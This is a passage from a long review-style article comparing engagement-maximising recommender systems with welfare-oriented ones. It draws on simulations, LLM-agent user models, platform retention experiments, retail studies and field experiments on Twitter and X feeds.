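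Khambatta and colleagues reply that a recommender can learn each person's own ideals, whereas an ordinary nudge usually requires a designer to decide what is good for everyone. They would also give users direct control, letting them ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, for instance, whatever they had clicked on before. This answers the worry that a company will impose its own values, but it doesn't settle how much weight ideals should have, since people in their experiment enjoyed their reading less when the recommender followed their ideals. Some participants may also have said that an article on personal finance left them better off because that seemed the respectable answer.

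## What a simulation result does and does not show

Most of the comparisons so far come from mathematical models and simulations, in which researchers decide how users behave. Such a study shows what follows from its assumptions. Running the simulation more times won't show whether those assumptions hold on YouTube or X.

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two uses of models. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working physical model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to test a proposed dam. The tests indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do great ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, does not resemble any real city. Its residents have a single preference, for living near people like themselves. Schelling showed that this preference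 alone can produce segregated neighbourhoods, but not how much of the segregation in any real city it explains.

Nearly all the recommender models described so far are closer to Schelling's than to the model of the bay. They can still refute a claim that something always happens, because one counterexample is enough. *Recommendation and Temptation*, for example, refutes the claim that recommending the most valuable item always serves users better than recommending the most clickable one. But a model can't show how common an outcome is. Kleinberg and colleagues can calculate the welfare gap for a feed with a moreishness of 0.8, but somebody would have to measure how many real feeds are like that. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that good results in simulation are no "carte blanche" to claim good results on a real platform, although simulations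 can catch many problems before launch.

### Seven questions to ask

A welfare gap in a simulation may come from the mechanism under study or from how the researchers set up and reported the experiment, and either can also hide a gap.

1. Does the definition of engagement create the conflict? In Carvalho's network it does, because only users with a defecting neighbour ask for recommendations. The opposite mistake is to count clicks as both engagement and welfare, which makes the gap zero by definition.

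2. Did both policies get equally good training? A badly trained engagement maximiser may serve users well by accident, as one of Carvalho's did. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided this by using a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. They rejected deep Q-learning, which is more practical for large platforms, because it might have settled on a safe policy that was merely good. Their result therefore describes the best policy for getting clicks, which a real system might never find.

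3. Did the researchers vary one parameter at a time? If they change two together, the effects may cancel out and hide a gap. Comparing separate studies is harder still. Winecoff and colleagues discuss four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two of them blame the recommender's feedback loop and two blame users' own behaviour. But they also differ in how users choose and in how they measure narrowing, so nobody can tell what explains the disagreement.

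4. Do they report the spread across runs? Suppose everyone ends up cooperating in six out of ten runs under the aligned policy and five out of ten under the engagement maximiser, and nobody does in the rest. The averages differ by 10 points, but chance could easily explain that. Reporting only the best three runs for each policy would put both at 100% and hide any real gap.

5. Which baseline did they use? In one example from Immorlica and colleagues, engagement ranking beats random recommendations but loses to quality ranking. A study that compared it only with random recommendations would miss the welfare gap.

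6. Can users leave? In the worked example for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user quits once moreishness passes 0.8, so the gap never exceeds 4. By the same formula, a user who had to keep using a feed with a moreishness of 0.9 would get −5, for a gap of 9. Measuring only the users who stay can hide a gap.

7. Does the aligned policy use information no platform has? Carvalho's recommender knows who cooperates, and quality ranking needs to know how good every item is. Part of the gap may then come from better information, not from a better goal. Carroll and colleagues tested how much this matters in their simulation. Their penalised planning recommender had a combined score of 16.05 when it trained on the true simulated users. When it trained on a model learned from 7,500 recorded histories, it still scored 15.52. However, the learned model started with the correct formula for how users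 choose.

### The models compared

| Model | Engagement | Welfare | Can users leave? | Do creators respond? | How the engagement maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | Requests for a new neighbour | Final share of cooperators | No, but they can switch recommender in some runs | No | Worse at every size tested, by very different amounts |
| Besbes and colleagues | Choosing a recommended item | Utility of the user's choices | They can skip items, but always return | No | Worse if it is short-sighted or fans of niche items are very rare |
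| Kleinberg and colleagues | Session length | System 2's utility | Yes | No | Anything from no loss to losing the whole benefit |
| Immorlica and colleagues | Retweets or session length, for example | Utility of the item consumed | They can refuse items | Yes | Sometimes worse than random recommendations |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Clicks | None | No | No | Polarises partisan users |
| Carroll and colleagues | Fit with current tastes | Fit with current, initial and undisturbed tastes | No | No | With planning, best by current tastes and worst by the others |
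| *Recommendation and Temptation* | Choosing a recommended item | Enrichment from whatever the user chooses | They can take the outside option | No | Better than naive welfare ranking if the alternatives are bad enough |

Counting the unfavourable results in the last column wouldn't show how common harm is, because researchers tend to choose settings where the mechanism they are studying matters. The table does show a gap in the research, since none of these models covers a platform where creators respond to the ranking and users' tastes also change with it, although real platforms may well be like that. Only one model lets creators respond, and its users have fixed tastes.

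### When one line of code changes the answer

A finding can also depend on a detail of measurement that few readers would notice. Winecoff and colleagues spent months replicating two published simulations, including Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's study of feedback loops. To measure how alike users become, Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with a similar one and calculated how much their items overlapped. They then compared the result with that of an "ideal" recommender that knows everyone's true tastes.

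Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes, whereas the original study had paired them by the algorithm's estimate of their tastes, a difference of one line of code out of hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did when the original pairing was used. When users were paired by true tastes, two standard algorithms, matrix factorisation and content filtering, made them less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than random recommendations did.

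Both definitions are reasonable, but pairing users by the algorithm's estimates may exaggerate the effect, because an algorithm tends to recommend the same items to people it has classified as similar. The discrepancy concerns how alike users become and doesn't directly challenge the separate finding about their utility.

### Simulated users and real ones

Every simulation of a feed needs a rule for what users pick from it, and most simulations apply the same rule to every user. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested 14 such rules against the film ratings of 2,461 MovieLens users. They trained five recommenders on ratings from 2008 and simulated the next two years in 24 rounds of 30 days. In each round, the recommender offered every user ten films, the rule picked some of them, and the recommender retrained on the result. They then compared the simulated choices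 with the films each user had rated.

Even the best combination of rule and recommender picked a film that the user really rated in the same period in only 4.2% of rounds. This is a hard test, because people rated about two films a month out of nearly 14,000, so the researchers also compared the mix of genres. The best rule on average made each item about a quarter as likely to be chosen as the one above it in the list, but it was the best fit for at most 25.8% of users.

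That figure may overstate how much users vary. Five of the 14 rules are versions of the same formula, and together they were the best fit for 54% of users on the recommender where the winning rule did best. Several rules also scored almost the same, so chance probably decided which one came first for many people. Giving each user their own best rule improved the match only slightly, from 0.873 to at most 0.878, even though the researchers had selected the rules using the same two years of data.

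The rule can still change which recommender looks best. If users pick two films at random from the list, the RP3β algorithm gives them a more realistic mix of genres than random recommendations do, by 0.858 to 0.840. If they pick the two most popular films on the list, random recommendations give the more realistic mix, by 0.853 to 0.847. These scores measure realism, not welfare, but a welfare comparison could reverse in the same way.

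Fitting a rule to each person's past behaviour doesn't help much if the person changes. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) fitted a model of memory to six months of music listening by 1,262 people, who were 12 to 25 years old at the start, and then simulated four more years. Real listeners drifted away from their early tastes, and younger ones drifted further. The simulated listeners also drifted, but age had no overall effect on how far they drifted. They stayed too close to their early tastes with one recommender and moved too far from them with the other. This is a reason for caution about methods, such as Carroll and colleagues', that predict changes in taste from past behaviour, especially for teenagers.

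### Language models in place of users

Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used 500 of these simulated users, with personas drawn from an American election survey that included details such as age, party and religion. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly selected user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Its timeline had ten posts, half from accounts it followed and half popular posts by others.

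The agents formed a divided and very unequal network. About 92% of ties stayed within a political group, if the index that Larooij and Törnberg report is defined in the usual way. The most-followed 10% of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, running each five times:

- A chronological order for posts from accounts the agent didn't follow cut the largest following from 203 to 56, but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
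- Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality less, and had no measurable effect on political division.
- Boosting posts from the other side had little effect on anything.
- Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning reduced ties within political groups to about 87% and weakened the advantage of partisan agents, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding biographies, barely changed the structure of the network.

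The improvement from favouring empathetic posts is less certain than it looks, because one of the five unmodified runs also had about 87% of ties within political groups. In that run, partisan agents had almost no advantage (a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 in the other four).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in how social networks grow rather than in ranking algorithms. The chronological test supports this for political division, which persisted without engagement ranking, but not for inequality, which fell sharply. They also describe their changes as more extreme than a real platform would make, and treat the effects as upper bounds. But each ranking change applied to only half of the timeline, whereas a platform could re-rank all of it.

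Larooij and Törnberg's simulation cannot show a welfare gap, because it doesn't measure how well off anyone is. It also gives agents turns at random, so no feed could make them spend less time on the platform. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge leaving open whether changes like those they simulated are compatible with high engagement and satisfied users.

### Do the agents behave like people?

Language-model agents can write posts and give reasons for their choices, which simple rules can't do. But Larooij and Törnberg note that these agents are black boxes and may carry social biases from their training. An agent with a Republican persona might act out a stereotype, which would exaggerate political division. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) tests several ways of imitating X users in English and German, and argues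 that researchers should check how realistic their agents are in the same setting the agents were fitted to.

Two other known faults matter for comparisons of engagement and welfare. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated users tend to accept most film suggestions regardless of the tastes in their profiles, while real users reject nearly half. Agents that rarely refuse would make almost any recommender look good, and would remove the main check on bad items in several of the models above. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affects what the user prefers, which distorts satisfaction scores. A researcher who made agents more active could therefore accidentally change their measured welfare.

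*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a field experiment on people. The 13,835 agents browsed feeds of 40 real tweets over 20 rounds. Adding two posts from reliable news outlets to each feed raised news's share of the feed by 4.93 percentage points and its share of the agents' engagement by 6.55 points. The ratio of the engagement increase to the feed increase was therefore 1.33. It was 1.11 when four posts were added, and 1.36 in the field experiment, which increased the amount of news that YouTube recommended to real users.

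The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the simulation. An agent that picked posts at random would have a ratio of about 1, because its engagement with news would rise in proportion to the amount of news in the feed. The measures also differ, since the YouTube experiment counted videos watched and the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

The agents responded most strongly to a post's position in the feed, and this result has no such check. Moving the two added posts from random positions to the top of the feed raised news from 7.6% to 40.8% of engagement. But in unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' engagement already went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model processes the whole feed as one long text, so the agents' response may partly reflect how such models handle long texts. Li and colleagues therefore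 advise caution about the size of this effect.

Both this study and Larooij and Törnberg's main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models might imitate people better or worse. Li and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers would record the agents' predictions before running the experiment on real users.

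## Optimising for return visits and survey answers

Companies can test their recommenders on real users and have put a lot of work into finding out what makes people come back. An engagement maximiser built on that work can behave very differently from one that maximises clicks. Optimising for clicks favours items that look tempting, and optimising for watch time favours items that hold people's attention once they have clicked. *Retention*, meaning whether users keep coming back over days, weeks or months, also depends on how people feel afterwards.

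### Clicks this week or visits next month

Suppose a platform has to choose between two feeds for people who visit every day. (The numbers are invented.) A clickbait feed gets 12 clicks per visit, but each day 10% of its remaining users leave for good. A more careful feed gets 10 clicks per visit and loses 8% a day. If r is the share of users who stay from one day to the next, each person who starts with a feed will produce on average

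clicks over n days = clicks per visit × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

| Length of the test | Clickbait feed | Careful feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 days | 92.5 | 86.1 |
| 31 days | 115.4 | 115.6 |
| No limit | 120 | 125 |

The careful feed eventually gets more clicks, but a two-week test would favour the clickbait. Real platforms lose users much more slowly than this, so the careful feed would take longer to catch up.

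*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximise" something. The ranking formula uses predicted clicks and similar quantities. Teams usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. Companies judge teams over six to twelve months by comparing users who got the new features with a group who never did. The company as a whole has goals such as revenue or the number of daily users. A company can therefore sincerely aim for retention while approving changes that raise clicks but lose users.

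In an earlier note, *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) writes that platform leaders care mainly about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for it. Teams often get short-term engagement targets anyway, because engagement is easier to measure.

### What long tests found

The 2024 paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, who represented seven large platforms and several research institutions. It sets out what they agreed on and lists the public evidence for each point. Three of the public examples show the same reversal as the invented feeds:

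| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube moved from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |

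In Facebook's test, most of the effect came from switching off the penalties for clickbait and pages full of advertisements. A platform that wanted those users to return two years later had a commercial reason to keep the penalties.

Engagement still has some use as a guide. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with a chronological feed. In 2020, a roughly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

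But those figures measure time and posts seen. The evidence on retention comes mostly from long experiments that platforms described at the workshop but have not published. Cunningham puts the typical gain in daily active users at between 1% and 9%. The normal feed in these experiments includes many terms besides engagement, and the "chronological" feeds usually keep some quality filters, so the experiments don't compare pure engagement ranking with pure chronological order.

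Two more of the workshop's conclusions rest largely on what participants said. One is that active responses, such as following someone or writing a long comment, predict future retention better than passive ones. The other is that many kinds of quality score raise long-term retention. The YouTube and Facebook examples support the second conclusion, but nobody outside the companies can check how many quality scores failed to help.

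### Why a retention maximiser gives up some engagement

A *quality score* rates an item the same way regardless of who is viewing it, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a post is to be spam. Cunningham argues that engagement and quality are negatively related, although both are positively related to retention. These relationships can all hold at once, and they explain why platforms use both engagement and quality scores.

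If all three are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average, the best estimate of how much a post contributes to retention is

[(ρₑ − γρ_q) × engagement + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × quality] / (1 − γ²)

where ρₑ and ρ_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The formula then gives engagement a weight of 0.51 and quality a weight of 0.35. If a platform shows only the top 10% of posts, the averages for those posts are:

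| Rule for choosing posts | Engagement | Quality | Contribution to retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 1.75 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| Quality only | −0.53 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Best mixture for retention | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Ranking by engagement alone produces better retention than an unranked feed, even though the posts it selects are worse than average. The best mixture produces nearly a quarter less engagement than that ranking but almost a third more retention. With these correlations, a platform that aimed only to retain its users would still show them better posts than an engagement ranking does.

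The true correlations are hard to measure. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality. If the analyst looked only at posts that users had seen, the ranking could have produced some of that pattern. Posts that are both unengaging and low quality are rarely shown, so the unengaging posts that users do see tend to be of higher quality.

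Optimising for retention also gives a platform little reason to remove some of the content that critics worry about most. Cunningham separates low-quality content from sensitive content, which includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting sensitive content often reduces retention, and users often rate it fairly positively. (Cunningham lists its correlation with retention as zero in a table but describes it as positive in the text.) Platforms do demote it, partly on principle and partly because of advertisers, regulators and the press. Neither retention nor the viewer's survey answers will measure any harm it does to other people.

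### Asking people about single items

Surveys are the most obvious source of information that clicks don't contain. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used *item-level surveys*, which ask about one post or video. Models predict the answers of users who weren't surveyed, but these predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

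The wording of survey questions matters a good deal. Several participants found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" was an easy standard to meet. Cunningham adds that people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time.

Platforms can also learn from rarer signals. Facebook built a model that predicts whether someone will click the X on a post to hide it. Using this model in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Workshop participants thought that approval from people who usually disagree was a good sign of quality. Settings that let users adjust the feed help less, because on most platforms only a few per cent of people use them.

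According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, item-level surveys can increase retention. The claim is weaker in the section on this point, which reports that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, while others had surveys that didn't. The paper cites no clear public evidence either way.

In *Retentive Relevance*, published by Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people straight after a video recommendation how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and used them to predict who would return the next day. Their baseline model already included each person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days.

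| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

One answer about one video improved the prediction by a surprisingly large five points. The third row matters more for welfare. Whether people thought a video was worth their time is much closer to a measure of how well it served them, and it didn't help predict whether they would come back. At least from one day to the next, a platform can improve its forecasts of retention without learning anything about whether people's time was well spent.

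Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict the chance that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for a given video. Videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 got a fixed boost in the ranking, those below 0.38 lost points in proportion to how far below they were, and the rest kept their score. After 14 days, the number of sessions per user was 0.03% higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.004% to 0.056%), or about three extra sessions in every 10,000. There were clearer falls in reports of content (1.36%) and clicks on "not interested" (2.6%).

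The results are good for users as far as they go, because they saw less that they wanted to get rid of. But the published table includes only statistically significant changes, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day forecast and a two-week test don't establish longer-term value to users.

Answers to surveys about life in general are even harder to change. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in well-being between users who had the ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Small effects can still matter across a billion people, and a test on individuals misses effects that spread through friends or publishers.

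### Reading value from the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on the two-system model and try to distinguish impulse from considered preference by when people return. They assume that a session that appeals to impulse brings people back soon or not at all, while a valuable one keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

In their model, every user has a base rate of visits, and each session temporarily raises it:

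extra visits per day, t days later = a × 4e⁻⁴ᵗ + b × e⁻ᵗ

Here a is the average number of further visits that a session triggers by impulse, and b is the number it triggers because it was useful. The rates of decay, 4 and 1, come from the paper's simulations. (The paper gives no unit of time, so days are an assumption.) Two invented sessions show how this works:

| | Moreish session (a = 0.4, b = 0.1) | Valuable session (a = 0.1, b = 0.4) |
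|---|---|---|
| Extra visits per day, immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| After one day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| After two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits triggered directly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both feeds get the same total number of visits. If the base rate is 0.3 visits a day, users of either feed will average 0.6, because each visit triggers half a visit more, which triggers a quarter, and so on. A platform that only counted visits would have no reason to prefer the valuable feed. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could maximise daily users by making sessions so moreish that people keep coming back on impulse. Their recommender uses the timing of visits to estimate b, then ranks items by how much they contribute to b.

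They prove that this is possible with enough data, provided the two effects fade at different speeds and users see varied enough content. In simulations, their recommender reached the highest utility available. A recommender that maximised the sum of moreishness and utility, a stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much utility once the two conflicted even slightly. It did much better when most of the catalogue was useful.

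The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. One of the tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, which would help if they also return for similar reasons. The proof also requires that what people see does not depend on when they visited before, which would not hold for a recommender that learns from every visit. Nobody has tested the method on real users.

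### Films and furniture

Engagement objectives probably work best in film catalogues and shops. A Netflix subscriber chooses a film from a menu and can cancel after a disappointing month. A shop learns that a recommendation was bad when the buyer returns the product.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of daily viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Most of the extra viewing from recommendations comes from showing titles to the right people, and much less from displaying them prominently.

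These are estimates of consumption. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about value to users because viewing data can't show why recommending a title makes people more likely to choose it. Their model represents this effect as a "bonus" for every recommended title. The bonus benefits the viewer if it reflects time saved searching, but it may not if it reflects temptation.

A large experiment comes a little closer to measuring satisfaction. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with one that engineers kept improving over 60 days in 2025. Among 8.56 million subscribers, the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with any viewing by 0.21%. They also raised the number of positive thumbs ratings by 0.57% and the number of titles completed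 by 1.3%, although a title could count as completed after as little as 15 minutes.

The share of titles that got a positive rating and the share watched for at least 30 minutes both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that subscribers found more titles they liked and also tried some marginal ones they would otherwise have skipped. That seems like a modest gain for viewers, but the experiment didn't measure what they would have done with the extra time.

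Shops provide better evidence on welfare because people pay for each item. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used an experiment in which a large online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched more and bought more. The researchers estimated that *consumer surplus*, which is roughly what a purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price and the effort of finding it, rose substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit. They think retailers may choose rankings that suit consumers in order to keep them as customers.

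*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of the furniture retailer Wayfair. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to send a product back than those who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. A returned product is good evidence that the customer regretted buying it, and video platforms have no close equivalent.

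All of these studies compare personalised rankings with a simpler or older system. They support the claim that personalised rankings beat a baseline, but they don't measure the welfare gap, which would require a comparison with a ranking designed for consumers. Two other papers compare objectives. In simulations based on a film retailer's experiment, *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems* finds that a recommender that maximises profit gives consumers 8% less surplus than one that maximises surplus. Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* finds that cheaper and better products gain more sales from a high position. Ranking to maximise the number of sales therefore tends to help consumers too, while ranking to maximise revenue may favour expensive products.

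Consumer surplus is also an imperfect measure of welfare, because it treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. That is more reasonable when someone buys a dining chair than when they watch a fifth episode at midnight. Sellers may also respond to the ranking, as creators do. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Kaye (2025) studies markets in which the platform ranks products and sellers set prices. If a seller knows that its product will be shown to the buyers who like it most, it can charge more, and those buyers lose some of what they gained from the ranking.

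### When people return out of habit

The commercial case for serving users well assumes that people leave when a service is bad for them. Habit weakens that assumption, because the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song showed that past use leads to more use later. A platform that maximises retention therefore benefits from forming habits, whether or not those habits serve the user.

Looking at the timing of visits doesn't solve the problem. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, anything that fades slowly counts as utility, and a habit that lasts for weeks would fade more slowly than the memory of most good videos. They say they leave out long-term addiction, in which people may return whatever their experience was. The survey question in *Retentive Relevance* has a similar problem, because someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" without having liked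 the video much.

### When people stay because others do

People may also return to a platform they would rather be rid of because everyone they know is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake, in three steps:

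1. How much would you have to receive to deactivate your own account while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you have to receive if the other participating students at your university had been asked to deactivate too, in return for payment?
3. Would you want all participating students, including yourself, to deactivate, and what would you pay or need to receive for that?

The researchers told students that the large-scale deactivation would happen if they managed to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

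| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, which compares using TikTok with being left out while others use it, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to its average user. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, the same user is $24 worse off. Together, these figures imply that being the only one without TikTok is about $79 worse than nobody having it. The corresponding figure for Instagram is $53.

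Unlike in the session model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, users here can't escape a net loss by quitting. Even a user with perfect foresight and self-control can be worse off than if the platform didn't exist, yet still be right to stay. High retention is therefore not evidence that the platform benefits its users.

To check whether the students were just expressing dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation and map apps, and users put a large positive value on those apps' existence. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Participants may also have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen. Those in the Instagram study gave it a 45% chance on average. Participants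 who thought it more likely were keener on it, so doubt probably made the measured losses too small.

The researchers asked people why they still used a platform they wished would disappear. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, and people also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction, according to the team's 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*. The brief points out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. A recommender that maximises retention might learn to do the same, for example by promoting posts that make sense only to people who were on the app the day before.

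However, the experiment did not vary the recommender. Some of the $24 may come from how TikTok ranks videos, and some from a whole campus being on the app. An aligned recommender could remove only the first part, unless it also made the app easier to leave.

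## Experiments on real feeds

Platforms' own tests mostly measure whether a ranking brings people back. Outside researchers have been more interested in how a feed affects people's feelings and politics, and several teams have tested this without a platform's permission. Some pay users to switch between feeds that the platform already offers. Others ask volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders, hides or adds posts before the feed reaches the screen.

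These experiments use real users and posts, which removes the main weakness of the simulations. But they compare engagement ranking only with baselines and partial fixes. No participant has spent weeks with a feed designed to maximise their welfare.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, researchers collected two short feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the other held the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users saw the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. That last answer is a stated preference, and of the study's measures it comes closest to measuring welfare. Some users repeated the exercise in later waves,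 bringing the total to 1,730 sessions.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those from a chronological feed, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. But they made users happier too, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional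 tweets in general, and angry ones much more than the rest.

In Twitter's own long-running test, people also looked at far more posts with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm apparently raised use a good deal while choosing tweets that people wanted only slightly more than those in the chronological feed.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. This feed must score at least as well as the other two on stated preference, because it is ranked by users' own answers, so the comparison that matters is on other measures. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier.

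However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. The feed cut hostility towards the user's own side but left hostility towards the other side about as common as before. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm and 11% of those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm had made feeds less of an echo chamber. A platform that gave people what they said they wanted could therefore make their feeds both calmer and more one-sided.

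Breaking ties differently may avoid this problem. Many tweets had the same score, so the researchers tried favouring those without hostility towards the other side. The resulting feed satisfied stated preferences equally well, contained much less divisive material and did not strengthen echo chambers. However, the pool of tweets was very small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it. Users might welcome civil tweets from opponents if a feed could find enough of them. Nobody browsed this third feed, so its effect on time spent on the platform is unknown.

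### Switching to a chronological feed, and back

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the normal algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to a summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

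Gauthier and colleagues point out that the result would look the same whether the algorithm had no political influence or had already influenced users in a way that lasted. They therefore tested switching in both directions on X, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people, roughly three-quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

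Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions and lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

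Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who returns to a chronological feed keeps seeing posts from accounts the algorithm led them to follow. This explanation fits the data, but the people who started on the chronological feed had turned down X's default setting, so they may respond to an algorithm differently from other users.

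A change in political opinion is not in itself a gain or a loss in welfare. Well-being and *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) are closer to welfare, and there was no significant effect on either. Party loyalty didn't change either, although the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, cautions that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

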